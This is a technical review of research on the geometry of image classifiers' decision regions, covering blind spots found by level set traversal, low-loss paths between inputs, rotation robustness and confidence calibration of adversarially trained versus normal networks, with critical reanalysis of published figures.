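Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found a large drop in confidence partway along the line between inputs that a normally trained ResNet-50 assigns to the same class. For example, one input could be a photograph of a terrier, and the other a photograph of a goose that an attack has slightly altered so that the network labels it "terrier" with high confidence.

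The group did this for 1,000 pairs of images and plotted the median confidence in the target class at each point along the line. The median was high at both ends and close to zero in between. On individual lines, confidence often fell abruptly and erratically.

A likely reason is that mixing weakens the adversarial perturbation. If δ is the perturbation, the mixture is

(1 − t)·(goose + δ) + t·terrier = [(1 − t)·goose + t·terrier] + (1 − t)·δ

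At t = 0.3, the picture is still 70% goose, but the perturbation has lost 30% of its strength. If the weakened perturbation can no longer make the model classify the picture as a terrier, the line leaves the terrier region and returns only when the terrier image dominates the blend. The published curves show confidence only in the target class, so they don't show which class the model predicts where that confidence dips.

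Balasubramanian and colleagues describe standard adversarial attacks as "disconnected", but the drop in confidence shows only that the straight line between the images leaves the high-confidence set. A curved path could still stay inside it, like the paths Fawzi and colleagues found within decision regions.

The valley experiment included no robust network. Repeating it on one would require some changes, because an attack with a small perturbation budget often can't produce high confidence in the target class on a robust network, and the line would then have no high-confidence starting point. The paper tests robust networks on lines that end at blind spots found by a search, but blind spots are a different kind of input.

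### Barriers and ways around them

How far confidence drops along a line between two images depends on the two images. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the drop with the cross-entropy loss, where it appears as a peak, or barrier. They used GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, and compared two sets of 5,000 lines. Each line in the first set joined two real images of the same class, while each line in the second joined a real image to an adversarial example made from a photograph of another class.

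| Loss along the line | Two real images | Real image and adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, mean | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Peak, median | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Rise above the worse endpoint, mean | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| Rise above the worse endpoint, median | 0.47 | 5.30 |

At the median peak loss, confidence falls to about 17% between two real images and 0.25% between a real image and an adversarial example. More than half of the average peak between real images comes from the network's already high loss on one of the two photographs rather than from a barrier between them. A rise in loss of 1.00 divides the confidence at the worse endpoint by about 2.7, and a rise of 5.19 divides it by about 180.

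This contrast isn't due to the adversarial perturbation alone, because images along the line from a golf ball to an altered photograph of a revolver also show more and more of the revolver, while those between two photographs of golf balls show only golf balls. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the revolver from that of the perturbation.

The difference is regular enough to help detect attacks. Vrabel and colleagues trained a detector on the logits of another network, VGG-16, for CIFAR-10 images, and on the loss along a line from each image to a reference image of its predicted class. The detector was 93.7% accurate for a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner, but only 69.8% accurate for the attack that takes a single gradient step. The single-step attack pushes an image away from its correct class without aiming for another, which makes the barrier less distinct.

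To find a way around a barrier between images A and C, the group used this procedure:

1. Find the point B on the line where the loss is highest.
2. Adjust B to lower the loss, moving only at right angles to the line and penalising large or fine-grained changes.
3. Draw straight lines from A to the adjusted point B′ and from B′ to C.
4. If a barrier remains on either line, repeat the procedure there.

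For real images that the network already classified with almost no loss, one round was typically enough to keep the loss below 0.001, which means a confidence above 99.9%. In the paper's example with two photographs of jackfruit, B and B′ look almost identical. The largest change to any colour value was between 1% and 5% of the largest value in the image. The path from the golf ball to the altered revolver needed more rounds.

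Vrabel and colleagues found such a path for every pair they tested, and they call the existence of these paths input space mode connectivity. The valleys therefore don't divide a class into disconnected regions, at least in these examples.

But the corrections are about as large as the perturbations that robust networks learn to resist, which on ImageNet are usually limited to 4/255, or 1.6% of the colour range. As the paper points out, searching for B′ resembles searching for an adversarial example. The detours may be so short because a normal network is so sensitive to small changes. A robust network might have lower barriers, but the same correction would probably have less effect, so the path might need a larger detour. The paper doesn't test this, as it describes none of its networks as adversarially trained.

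Low-loss paths also exist in an untrained network. In a ResNet-18 with random weights, the group created artificial inputs with very low loss for one class and joined two of them with a low-loss path of four straight segments. Such a path is therefore not evidence that training has given the regions a meaningful shape.

The proposed explanation comes from percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells in a grid form connected paths. If the space of CIFAR-10 images is divided into small cubes, each cube shares a face with 6,144 others. Even if only 1% of the cubes belong to a given class, a path through that class has an average of about 61 ways to continue at each step, compared with 0.04 in a flat grid of squares. Vrabel and colleagues present this as a conjecture. The argument assumes that neighbouring cubes get their labels independently, which isn't true of neural networks.

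### Robust and normal networks on the same lines

None of these papers compares a robust network's confidence with a normal network's along the same lines between natural images, so they don't show whether adversarial training makes the valleys shallower or the drops more gradual.

The flatter loss measured around real images suggests that confidence should change more slowly near the ends of a line between two of them. It doesn't determine what happens in the middle, which is much farther from either image than the perturbations used in training.

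A fair comparison would also have to account for differences in starting confidence. If confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.50 in a normal network and from 0.60 to 0.30 in a robust one, the robust network's drop is smaller in absolute terms, but both lose about half their initial confidence. Plotting the predicted label as well would show whether the line leaves the decision region or only the region where confidence exceeds a given threshold.

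### Rotation and translation

Rotating or shifting a photograph also traces a curved path through image space, but unlike a blend, each image along it still shows one recognisable object. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) compared normal networks with networks given l∞ adversarial training. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted them by up to three pixels in each direction. To measure worst-case accuracy, they tried a grid of 775 combinations and counted an image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

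| Accuracy | MNIST, normal | MNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, normal | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 99.31% | 98.65% | 92.62% | 80.21% |
| Random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 88.02% | 60.93% | 58.33% |
| Worst shift | 89.80% | 34.13% | 66.17% | 59.02% |
| Worst rotation | 70.98% | 72.03% | 24.71% | 20.98% |
| Worst combination | 26.02% | 1.20% | 2.80% | 6.02% |

Adversarial training within an l∞ budget gave no general protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, it made the network far more vulnerable to shifts. On CIFAR-10, the standard and adversarially trained networks both kept just over a quarter of their original accuracy under the worst rotation. The rotated and shifted images usually lie well outside the l∞ boxes around the original images that adversarial training covers.

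A network's confidence can vary less while its label changes just as often, so accuracy doesn't show whether confidence became steadier. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images as they rotated and shifted them, and found many separate peaks. The angles that caused errors on ImageNet often formed several separate ranges, so a network could mislabel a photograph at one angle and label it correctly when it was turned further. The paper doesn't compare the confidence of normal and robust networks along these paths.

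Gradient searches tend to get stuck on minor peaks, so how well they find errors is an indirect clue to how smooth the loss is. The group ran 200 steps of gradient ascent over the angle and the shift, and compared the resulting accuracy with that of the full grid. On CIFAR-10, the search lowered the normal network's accuracy only to 62.69%, about a third of the grid's drop, but lowered the robust network's to 33.24%, or 63% of the grid's drop. The robust network's loss may therefore have been smoother along these paths. On MNIST, however, the search achieved 27% of the grid's drop for the normal network and only 18% for the robust one.

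Training on the transformations was much more effective. The group generated ten randomly rotated and shifted copies of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and shift from 2.80% to 69.17%, while accuracy on unchanged images fell by only about one percentage point.

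## Searches for blind spots

Adversarial training penalises a classifier for changing its label too easily, but not for keeping a label too long, such as when it still labels an image "goose" after a photograph of a goose has been turned into a picture of a terrier. Such a picture is a blind spot. Balasubramanian and colleagues designed a search for blind spots, named level set traversal, and in 2023 they found blind spots close to photographs of arbitrary other classes in both normal and robust networks.

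Adversarial training moved the blind spots further from those photographs. But one robust network also stayed confident over more of the space between the photographs and the blind spots, and the group concluded that adversarial training makes under-sensitivity worse. Results from the other networks they tested support this conclusion much more weakly.

Jacobsen and colleagues had already described excessive invariance in 2018, using a network that can reconstruct an input exactly from its internal features. Level set traversal needs only the gradient of the loss, so it works on ordinary classifiers.

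### Level set traversal

A level set contains every input that has exactly the same confidence in a given class, like a single contour line on a map. The search starts at a source image, such as a goose, and tries to reach a target image, such as a terrier, while staying at about the same height. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the offset Δ from the current image to the target.
2. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss for the source class.
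3. Remove the part of Δ that points along g, and move by a fraction η of what remains.
4. Add a small step against the gradient, which lowers the loss and so restores any confidence lost in the move. No colour value may change by more than ε in this step.
5. If confidence in the source class has fallen too far below its value at the source image, stop and return the previous image. Otherwise, repeat.

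The move in the third step is

η · (Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²) · g)

For ImageNet, the group set η to 0.01 and ε to 0.002, allowed confidence to fall by at most 0.2, and ran the search for up to 400 steps. It also smoothed the restoring steps with a moving average.

Suppose the gradient is (0, 2) and the offset to the target is (3, 4). Their dot product is 8 and the squared length of the gradient is 4, so the part of the offset along the gradient is (8/4) · (0, 2) = (0, 4). Removing it leaves (3, 0), and the image moves by 0.01 times that, or (0.03, 0). The restoring step would be −0.002 · (0, 2) = (0, −0.004), but the limit reduces it to (0, −0.002). The whole step is (0.03, −0.002).

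If the gradient stayed the same in this example, the search could never close the gap of 4 along the second axis. In an image with 150,528 dimensions, removing one direction usually has a much smaller effect, because a randomly oriented offset has only about 1/388 of its length along any given direction. The offset between two photographs isn't random, and the gradient turns as the image changes, so the real effect could be larger.

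A normally trained ResNet-50 barely slowed the search as it changed one photograph into another. The root mean squared error (RMSE) between the image and its target, which is the square root of the average squared difference per colour value, fell from 0.141 after 100 steps to 0.019 after 300, or 13.5% of the earlier value. With no classifier constraining it, the search would cover 1% of the remaining distance at every step, so those 200 steps would leave 13.4%.

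The restoring step is essential because a level set is curved, so repeated straight moves along it gradually drift off it. The step can be tiny, however. Without it, the final images had an average LPIPS of 0.147 to their targets. With the step limited to ε = 0.0002, a twentieth of one colour level, the average was 0.002.

A full search took about one second per image on a single graphics card, around four times as long as a 100-step PGD attack.

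### Why so many directions preserve confidence

For very small steps, confidence changes only along the gradient. An ImageNet image has 150,527 independent directions at right angles to the gradient, and all of them preserve confidence. If the gradient is never zero on a level set of confidence, the level set is a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space.

The search has to cover long distances, however, and the gradient changes along the way. This is easier to analyse in ReLU networks, which divide the d-dimensional image space into pieces where each logit is linear and so has a constant gradient. A line that crosses n pieces meets at most n gradients, so at least d − n directions are at right angles to all of them. If a line between two ImageNet photographs crossed 1,000 pieces, at least 149,528 such directions would remain. This argument is only a guide, because moving sideways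 from the line can lead into pieces with other gradients.

The fault in the classifier is that the search can reach an image of a terrier without lowering the classifier's confidence in "goose". The count is not evidence of a fault, because it applies equally to a smooth classifier that agrees with people about every image. Many changes, such as a different background, should leave that confidence unchanged.

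Balasubramanian and colleagues give a second argument, about how sensitivity in one direction relates to sensitivity in another. Take a linear function that turns an input x into an output Ax of the same size, where A is an invertible matrix. For any change v,

σ_min · ‖v‖ ≤ ‖Av‖ ≤ σ_max · ‖v‖

Here σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of A, the factors by which A scales lengths along a set of perpendicular directions. An adversarial attack searches for the direction of σ_max, where a small change has the greatest effect, while a search for under-sensitivity looks for the direction of σ_min, where even a large change has little effect. The ratio σ_max/σ_min is the condition number.

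Suppose the matrix A multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.01, so its condition number is 100. Shifting the output by 1 requires an input change of length 1 along the first axis, but of length 100 along the second. Dividing A by ten makes the function ten times less sensitive to the worst perturbation, but shifting the output by 1 along the second axis now requires a change of length 1,000. If the condition number is large and stays the same, making the function less sensitive to attacks also makes it more under-sensitive in other directions.

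But training can change the condition number. It could shrink the first factor to 0.1 and leave the second at 0.01, which would remove most of the function's vulnerability without making the second axis less sensitive. The argument therefore shows how adversarial training could worsen under-sensitivity, but not that it does.

The comparison with classifiers is also inexact. A linear ImageNet classifier maps 150,528 colour values to 1,000 logits, so at least 149,528 independent directions have no effect on its output, however robust it is. Under-sensitivity is a problem only when changes along those directions alter what people see in the image.

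### Blind spots as adversarial examples of the target

A blind spot found by moving from a goose photograph toward a terrier photograph is very close to the terrier photograph, but the classifier labels it "goose". It is therefore a targeted adversarial example of the terrier photograph, and adversarial training is meant to push such examples farther from the original image.

If the classifier labels the target correctly, no blind spot can be closer to the target than the target's margin. A robust network has larger margins, so its blind spots should look less like their targets. Balasubramanian and colleagues' measurements on ImageNet are consistent with this. They compared normal and robust versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, using about 1,000 source images with five random targets each. The robust networks came from RobustBench and had an l∞ budget of 4/255.

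| Average distance from blind spot to target | ResNet-50, normal | ResNet-50, robust | DeiT-S, normal | DeiT-S, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.002 | 0.057 | 0.024 | 0.219 |
| SSIM (1 means identical) | 0.990 | 0.915 | 0.973 | 0.898 |
| RMSE | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.046 |
| l2 distance | 3.1 | 11.3 | 4.3 | 17.8 |
| Largest change to a colour value | 0.046 | 0.746 | 0.116 | 0.821 |

Each l2 distance is the RMSE multiplied by the square root of 150,528, about 388. By every measure in the table, the robust network's blind spots are further from their targets. The robust ResNet-50's blind spots are still hard to tell from the target photographs, apart from occasional traces of the source, such as a hint of terrier in a picture of a meerkat. The robust DeiT-S's blind spots show clearly visible traces of the source but still look much more like the target.

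A change of 0.746 is consistent with robustness at 4/255, or 0.016. The change is about 48 times the perturbation budget, so the blind spots are far outside the box where adversarial training had any direct effect.

Such a large change can be hard to see because it affects very few colour values. With an RMSE of 0.029, at most about 230 of the 150,528 values can change by 0.746. Spreading the change evenly would still leave the blind spot outside the box, because every value would then change by 0.029, or 7.4/255.

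These distances are upper bounds, like the measured margins. The search stopped after 400 steps for every network, and Balasubramanian and colleagues note that robust networks need more steps to get equally close. The normal ResNet-50's distance of 3.1 is mostly due to the 400-step limit. Its results after 100 to 300 steps imply a starting distance of about 150, and an unobstructed search from there would still be about 2.7 from the target after 400 steps. The robust ResNet-50's distance is four times that, so its decision regions obstructed the search.

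### Blind spots on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 tests compared a normally trained WideResNet with three robust ones, all trained with a budget of 8/255. One used TRADES, and another used HAT, the helper-based method that discourages excessive margins. The third used adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a method by Wu and colleagues that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. The search ran for 300 steps from 1,000 source images, with one fixed target from each of the other nine classes.

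| Average | Normal | TRADES | HAT | AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS to target | 0.001 | 0.074 | 0.079 | 0.090 |
| SSIM to target | 0.985 | 0.742 | 0.717 | 0.695 |
| l2 distance to target | 1.1 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Largest change to a colour value | 0.071 | 0.599 | 0.652 | 0.653 |
| Confidence at the source image | 0.994 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.629 |

Again, the robust networks' blind spots are much further from their targets. HAT limits the margin with helper examples, but its results are similar to those of TRADES, so the helper examples neither removed the blind spots nor brought them noticeably closer.

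It is less certain that people would see the target class in all of these images. An l2 distance of 6.0 is more than twice the 2.75 between the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes, and an SSIM of about 0.7 indicates visible differences. Balasubramanian and colleagues judged similarity by these measures and by looking at examples, but did not ask other people to label the images. LPIPS is low for all three robust networks, but it only approximates human judgement.

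"High confidence" is also a weaker standard here. On CIFAR-10, the search allowed confidence to fall by up to 0.25 from its value at the source image. The AWP network's confidence starts at 0.629 on average, so it could fall to about 0.38, where another of the ten classes could have the highest confidence. The group reports that large drops were rare, so this probably affects few images.

### Star-shaped regions

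The search path bends because the gradient changes direction from step to step. Confidence also stays high along the straight line from the source to the blind spot, without the dip found on lines to ordinary adversarial examples. Balasubramanian and colleagues think the smoothing of the restoring steps helps keep confidence high along their lines.

The group therefore described the superlevel sets as "star-like". A set is star-shaped if it has a centre from which the straight line to every other point in the set stays inside it. A disc and a five-pointed star are star-shaped, but a horseshoe is not. Here, the centre is the source photograph, and each blind spot is the tip of a limb. Confidence drops quickly if the line from the photograph continues even slightly past the blind spot.

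The new finding is that the limbs of the star reach pictures of arbitrary other classes. The star shape itself is expected, because lines that all start at the same point always form a star-shaped set. This search can find only the star-shaped part of the superlevel set. The whole set can't be star-shaped around a typical photograph, because it also contains ordinary adversarial examples, and the straight lines from the photograph to those examples leave the set.

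The group suggests that there could be as many limbs as there are images in all other classes. Its experiments tested only about five limbs for each ImageNet source, but the suggestion is plausible because the search succeeds for nearly every random target. If the group is right, training a network to distinguish geese from terriers more carefully would remove only a few limbs out of a vast number. Training directly on blind spots would also be slow, because ten steps of the search at the usual setting cover only about 10% of the distance to the target.

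That pessimism may be excessive. Adversarial training never enumerates pairs of images, yet in the ResNet-50 it increased the distance between the tips of the limbs and their targets from about 3.1 to 11.3. Training around each photograph protects it from limbs from any source, at least within the box.

### The triangle test

A region could contain many high-confidence lines but little else, so the group also measured confidence between the lines. They formed triangles with the source image at one corner and two of its blind spots at the others. Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of the three images. Five blind spots per source give ten triangles, and the group measured confidence in the source class at 66 evenly spaced points in each.

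| Average confidence in the source class | ResNet-50, normal | ResNet-50, robust | DeiT-S, normal | DeiT-S, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the source image | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Along lines from source to blind spots | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Over the triangles | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The robust ResNet-50 is less confident than the normal one about the source photograph, but much more confident about the triangle. From this and related figures, Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "demonstrably exacerbates under-sensitivity".

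Even a perfect classifier would score above zero on this test, because blends near the source corner show mostly the source image and confidence in its class is reasonable. By symmetry, the source has the largest weight in a third of the triangle. A classifier that was certain of the source class in that third and gave it no confidence elsewhere would have a triangle confidence of about 0.33 and a path confidence of about 0.5. Both ResNets score above these values, and the robust one exceeds the triangle value by more.

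Averaging also hides the shape of the confident area. In the normal ResNet-50, 51% of the sampled points have a confidence within 0.1 of the source image's, and 54% are within 0.3. Because only about 3% of the points fall between those limits, confidence in most of the triangle is either close to the source image's or far below it, with a steep drop in between.

A triangle is only a two-dimensional slice. The group mentions testing shapes with more corners, but the number of sample points would grow too fast. Estimating the dimension of a high-confidence set requires a different method.

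### Does adversarial training make under-sensitivity worse?

The DeiT-S results don't clearly support the claim. Adversarial training lowered that network's triangle confidence from 0.68 to 0.59 and moved its blind spots away from their targets. As a percentage of the confidence at the source image, triangle confidence hardly changed (80% for the normal network and 78% for the robust one), while for the ResNet-50 it rose from 57% to 94%. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the robust DeiT-S as significantly less under-sensitive than the normal one, based on how far its blind spots are from the targets.

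They do see a sign of under-sensitivity in the share of each triangle where confidence stays close to the source image's:

| Allowed drop below source confidence | ResNet-50, normal | ResNet-50, robust | DeiT-S, normal | DeiT-S, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

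With an allowed drop of 0.3, the robust DeiT-S covers slightly more of the triangle than the normal one. But its source confidence is lower, so the same allowed drop gives it a lower threshold, about 0.46 compared with 0.55 for the normal network. At similar absolute thresholds, the normal network covers more. At about 0.55, it covers 73% of the triangle and the robust one covers 63%. At about 0.65, it covers 71% and the robust one covers 43%.

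The ResNet-50 result holds after the same correction. At a threshold of about 0.79, the normal network covers 53% of the triangle and the robust network covers 79%. These comparisons are approximate because the threshold varies from image to image and the calculation uses its average.

On CIFAR-10, the choice of threshold decides the answer:

| Average | Normal | TRADES | HAT | AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
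| Confidence along lines to blind spots | 0.985 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.770 |
| Triangle confidence | 0.857 | 0.888 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Share of triangle within 0.1 of source confidence | 0.81 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Staying within 0.1 of the starting confidence is much easier for the robust networks, so they may look far more under-sensitive in the last row. Their confidence along the lines is higher than at the source photograph, where TRADES, for example, averages only 0.745. The restoring step can raise a robust network's confidence well above its starting value, while a normal network that starts at 0.994 has almost no room to rise. At an absolute threshold of about 0.75, the normal network and the TRADES network both cover about 83% of the triangle. Average triangle confidence is slightly higher than in the normal network for two of the robust networks and lower for the third.

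The sample points may also distort the scores. Of the 66 points, 21 lie on the two edges that join the source to its blind spots, where the search has already made high confidence likely. If those points have the average path confidence, the other 45 average about 0.37 for the normal ResNet-50 and 0.78 for the robust one, and about 0.56 and 0.52 for the normal and robust DeiT-S. So the edges inflate all four scores but reduce the difference between the ResNets.

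The corners of the triangles matter more. Each network has its own blind spots, and those of the robust networks are less like the target photographs. Their triangles therefore cover less of the distance towards the other classes, which makes high confidence easier to maintain. An experiment with the normal ResNet-50 shows how strong this effect is. The group ran the search for different numbers of steps on 500 images:

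| Search steps | RMSE to target | LPIPS to target | Path confidence | Triangle confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.288 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.996 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.985 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.960 | 0.56 |

The normal network's triangle confidence falls from 0.91 to 0.56 as its blind spots approach their targets, even though the network doesn't change. The robust ResNet-50's blind spots have an average LPIPS of 0.057 and a triangle confidence of 0.83. At the same LPIPS, the normal network's triangle confidence would be about 0.69, so it is fairer to compare 0.83 with 0.69 than with 0.56. Matching the networks by RMSE instead gives about 0.64 for the normal one.

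Unequal corners therefore account for a third to a half of the difference. The remaining 0.14 to 0.19 is larger than the effect of other search settings. With different step sizes, the normal network's triangle confidence ranged from about 0.53 to 0.62 for blind spots about as close to their targets as those found with the default settings.

The claim holds for this one robust ResNet-50, but in a weaker form than the headline figures suggest. It doesn't hold for adversarial training in general, because the robust DeiT-S doesn't show the effect and the CIFAR-10 networks show little of it at equal confidence thresholds. The comparison also includes only one normal and one robust network of each ImageNet design. The normal and robust ResNet-50s came from different projects, so their training may have differed in other ways too.

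A more decisive experiment would test many robust and normal networks, stopping the search at the same LPIPS distance and using the same absolute confidence threshold for each. People would also need to say where in each triangle they stop seeing the source class.

### Later work on connected regions

Later papers have studied the shape of these regions but haven't compared it between normal and robust networks. Sadasivan's dissertation, *Robustness, Detectability, and Data Privacy in AI* (2025), repeats the claim about adversarial training, but he co-wrote the original study with three others, so this isn't independent confirmation.

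Vrabel and colleagues regard blind spots as pathological inputs from outside the training distribution. They found low-loss paths even in an untrained network, so a connection between a goose image and a blind spot is not surprising in itself. But their paths take detours, while level set traversal ends at images that a straight low-loss path can reach from the goose. Running level set traversal on an untrained network would show whether these straight paths come from training or from the network's design.

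Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, went from paths to surfaces. They asked whether decision regions have holes, which would be places where a loop of "goose" images surrounds something that isn't "goose" and can't shrink to a point without crossing it. A star-shaped region has no holes of this kind, because every loop can shrink towards the centre. The procedure was:

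1. Take four images with the same predicted label and join them into a loop, using paths that keep the label.
2. Fill the loop with a surface made of weighted averages of the four images.
3. Check the predicted label at a grid of points on the surface.
4. If any label is wrong, divide the surface into four patches and move each wrongly labelled new corner to a nearby point with the right label.
5. Repeat until every patch either passes the grid check or has four correct corners no more than half a grey level apart.

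Swaminathan and Akgün tested six ImageNet classifiers, including a ResNet-50 and three newer designs, with 1,000 loops each, and filled all 6,000. When they tried the method on an artificial region with a known hole, it correctly failed to fill loops around the hole, as long as the hole was at least as large as the method's resolution. This is good evidence that large holes are rare in the classifiers' regions, at least around loops of real photographs, though checking sampled points can miss small gaps.

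The first, undivided surface passed much less often, in 6.5% to 41.5% of cases depending on the network and in 15.9% for the ResNet-50. Each failure proves that the region isn't convex, because a convex region contains every weighted average of its points. These failures fit the triangle test, where the normal ResNet-50's confidence was low over nearly half of the area. However, the surface test checks only the label, and its loops join photographs with the same predicted label instead of blind spots.

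The regions were easier to fill in trained networks than in networks with random weights. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, about 82% of the sampled points on the first surface had the right label in the trained networks, compared with 7% in the random ones. Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks and 877 of 1,520 in the random ones. They had to subtract each logit's average value to get the random networks to predict more than one class, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

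Neither these experiments nor those by Vrabel and colleagues included an adversarially trained network. The evidence that adversarial training enlarges blind spots therefore still comes from the 2023 comparison, which predates the networks now ranked highest on RobustBench.

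## Comparisons across many published networks

Researchers also compare dozens of trained networks from public collections to find properties that vary with robustness. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks are consistently less confident than normally trained ones, especially on images they misclassify, but their confidence isn't always a better guide to how often they are right. Random noise has to change far more before a highly robust network assigns it to a class with high confidence. These comparisons cover many training recipes, including the one used for the top network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, but they can't show what causes the patterns.

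### Regularities and causes

Released networks differ in architecture, size, training images and objective all at once. A pattern that appears in most of them is probably not specific to one training setup, but properties that occur together may share a cause. For example, if extra training images made networks both more robust and less confident about noise, the two properties would be correlated across the networks even if neither affected the other.

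Pairing each robust network with a normal one of the same architecture removes one of these differences. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) did this in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* for 71 robust networks from RobustBench, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Some pairs still differ in training data, because the normal networks had no external data even where their robust partners did. One normal WideResNet-70-16 classified 87.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a robust partner reached 91.1% with the help of extra training images. At least four other robust networks have a normal partner with a clean accuracy of exactly 95.10%. These partners are probably the same network, which would mean the 71 pairs aren't independent.

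### Confidence in right and wrong predictions

Grabinski and colleagues recorded each network's confidence on clean test images, on images altered by PGD, and on images altered by Square Attack, which tries random changes without using gradients and stops when the label flips. They used two simple measures:

overconfidence = average confidence when the prediction is wrong

underconfidence = average of (1 − confidence) when the prediction is right

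Both would be zero in an ideal classifier. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks were much less overconfident than their normally trained counterparts, on clean and attacked images alike. Under PGD attack, the normal networks were more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones.

That result fits how PGD works. The attack keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so in a normal network it can push an image well past the boundary into another class's high-confidence region. In a robust network, the wrong predictions PGD produces have lower confidence, so the attack makes less progress beyond the boundary.

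### Less overconfident but not always better calibrated

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = average over images of |confidence − accuracy at that confidence|

Grabinski and colleagues report these averages for CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Normal networks | Robust networks |
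|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Altered by PGD | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Altered by Square Attack | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The RobustBench paper by Croce and colleagues reports the opposite ranking on clean images. The expected calibration error was 0.04 for a normal CIFAR-10 network and averaged 0.21 for l∞-robust ones. The two papers' results are nearly the same for robust networks and differ mainly for normal ones.

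The value of 0.67 can't be an ordinary ECE for a typical normal network. At any confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the sum of their distances from 1. If accuracy and average confidence are both 95%, these distances average 0.05 each, so the ECE can't exceed 0.10. The exponent in the 2022 paper's formula may explain the value. A large exponent makes the result depend mainly on the confidence levels with the largest gaps, and a normal network can have large gaps at confidence levels where few images fall. The figures from Croce and colleagues are therefore the better guide for clean images.

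One network can be less overconfident than another and still be worse calibrated. Suppose a normal network is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.98. Its overconfidence (its average confidence when wrong) is 0.98, but its ECE is 0.03. Suppose a robust network is right 85% of the time, with a confidence of 0.65 when it is right and 0.45 when it is wrong. Its overconfidence is 0.45, but its average confidence is 0.62, so its ECE is at least 0.23.

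Croce and colleagues also tried to correct the calibration by temperature rescaling, which divides all logits by a constant T. A T below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction. Nearly all the l∞-robust networks needed a T below 1, which means they were underconfident. Rescaling greatly reduced the difference in ECE between robust and normal networks but didn't remove it. Networks trained with l2 attacks could be better calibrated than the normal network before rescaling, but not after.

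Rescaling doesn't move the boundary, so much of the calibration difference on CIFAR-10 has nothing to do with the boundary's position.

More recent evidence from ImageNet doesn't show better calibration either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) evaluated 326 networks, including 11 matched pairs. Calibration error rose from 0.0056 with normal training to 0.0068 with adversarial training, a difference significant only at a very loose threshold (p < 0.2). These values combine the ECE with a variant of it, so they aren't comparable with the CIFAR-10 figures. Across all 326 networks, robustness to attacks did not correlate significantly with calibration error. Hesse and colleagues point out that earlier studies used fewer and older networks, which can lead to contradictory findings. The 2022 study did find lower calibration errors on ImageNet, but it tested only five robust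 networks there.

### Can confidence reveal mistakes?

Even a badly calibrated network can have higher confidence in its correct predictions than in its wrong ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Temperature rescaling changes the AUROC little because it mostly preserves the ranking of predictions by confidence.

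Grabinski and colleagues found little difference between robust and normal networks on clean images. One small normal ResNet scored 0.90 and a robust version 0.85. Under PGD attack, the robust network scored 0.96, while the normal network's score fell to 0.09, meaning that its mistakes nearly always had higher confidence than its correct predictions.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports a lower AUROC than the 2022 study for an adversarially trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Averaged over three training runs, the AUROC was 0.87 on clean images and 0.78 under a 20-step PGD attack, so confidence is still informative when a robust network is under attack, but less so than on clean images. The 2022 study may have scored higher because it sometimes compared correct predictions on clean images with mistakes on attacked ones, which is an easier test.

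### High-confidence images found from noise

All these measurements use photographs, or photographs with small changes. Salvatore and colleagues instead looked for high-confidence images in the rest of the space, starting from noise:

1. Choose every colour value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the log of the confidence in a chosen class, and move the image a short way along it.
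3. Clip any colour value that has left the permitted range.
4. Repeat until the confidence exceeds 0.9.

They collected up to a million such images for each class and measured how many directions the images spread over. The covariance matrix of the images describes this spread. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, and the participation ratio summarises them:

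participation ratio = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

For example, three eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2. The images vary in all three directions, but unevenly, so the result is the same as for two equal directions. Eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1 give 3, and eigenvalues of 6, 0 and 0 give 1.

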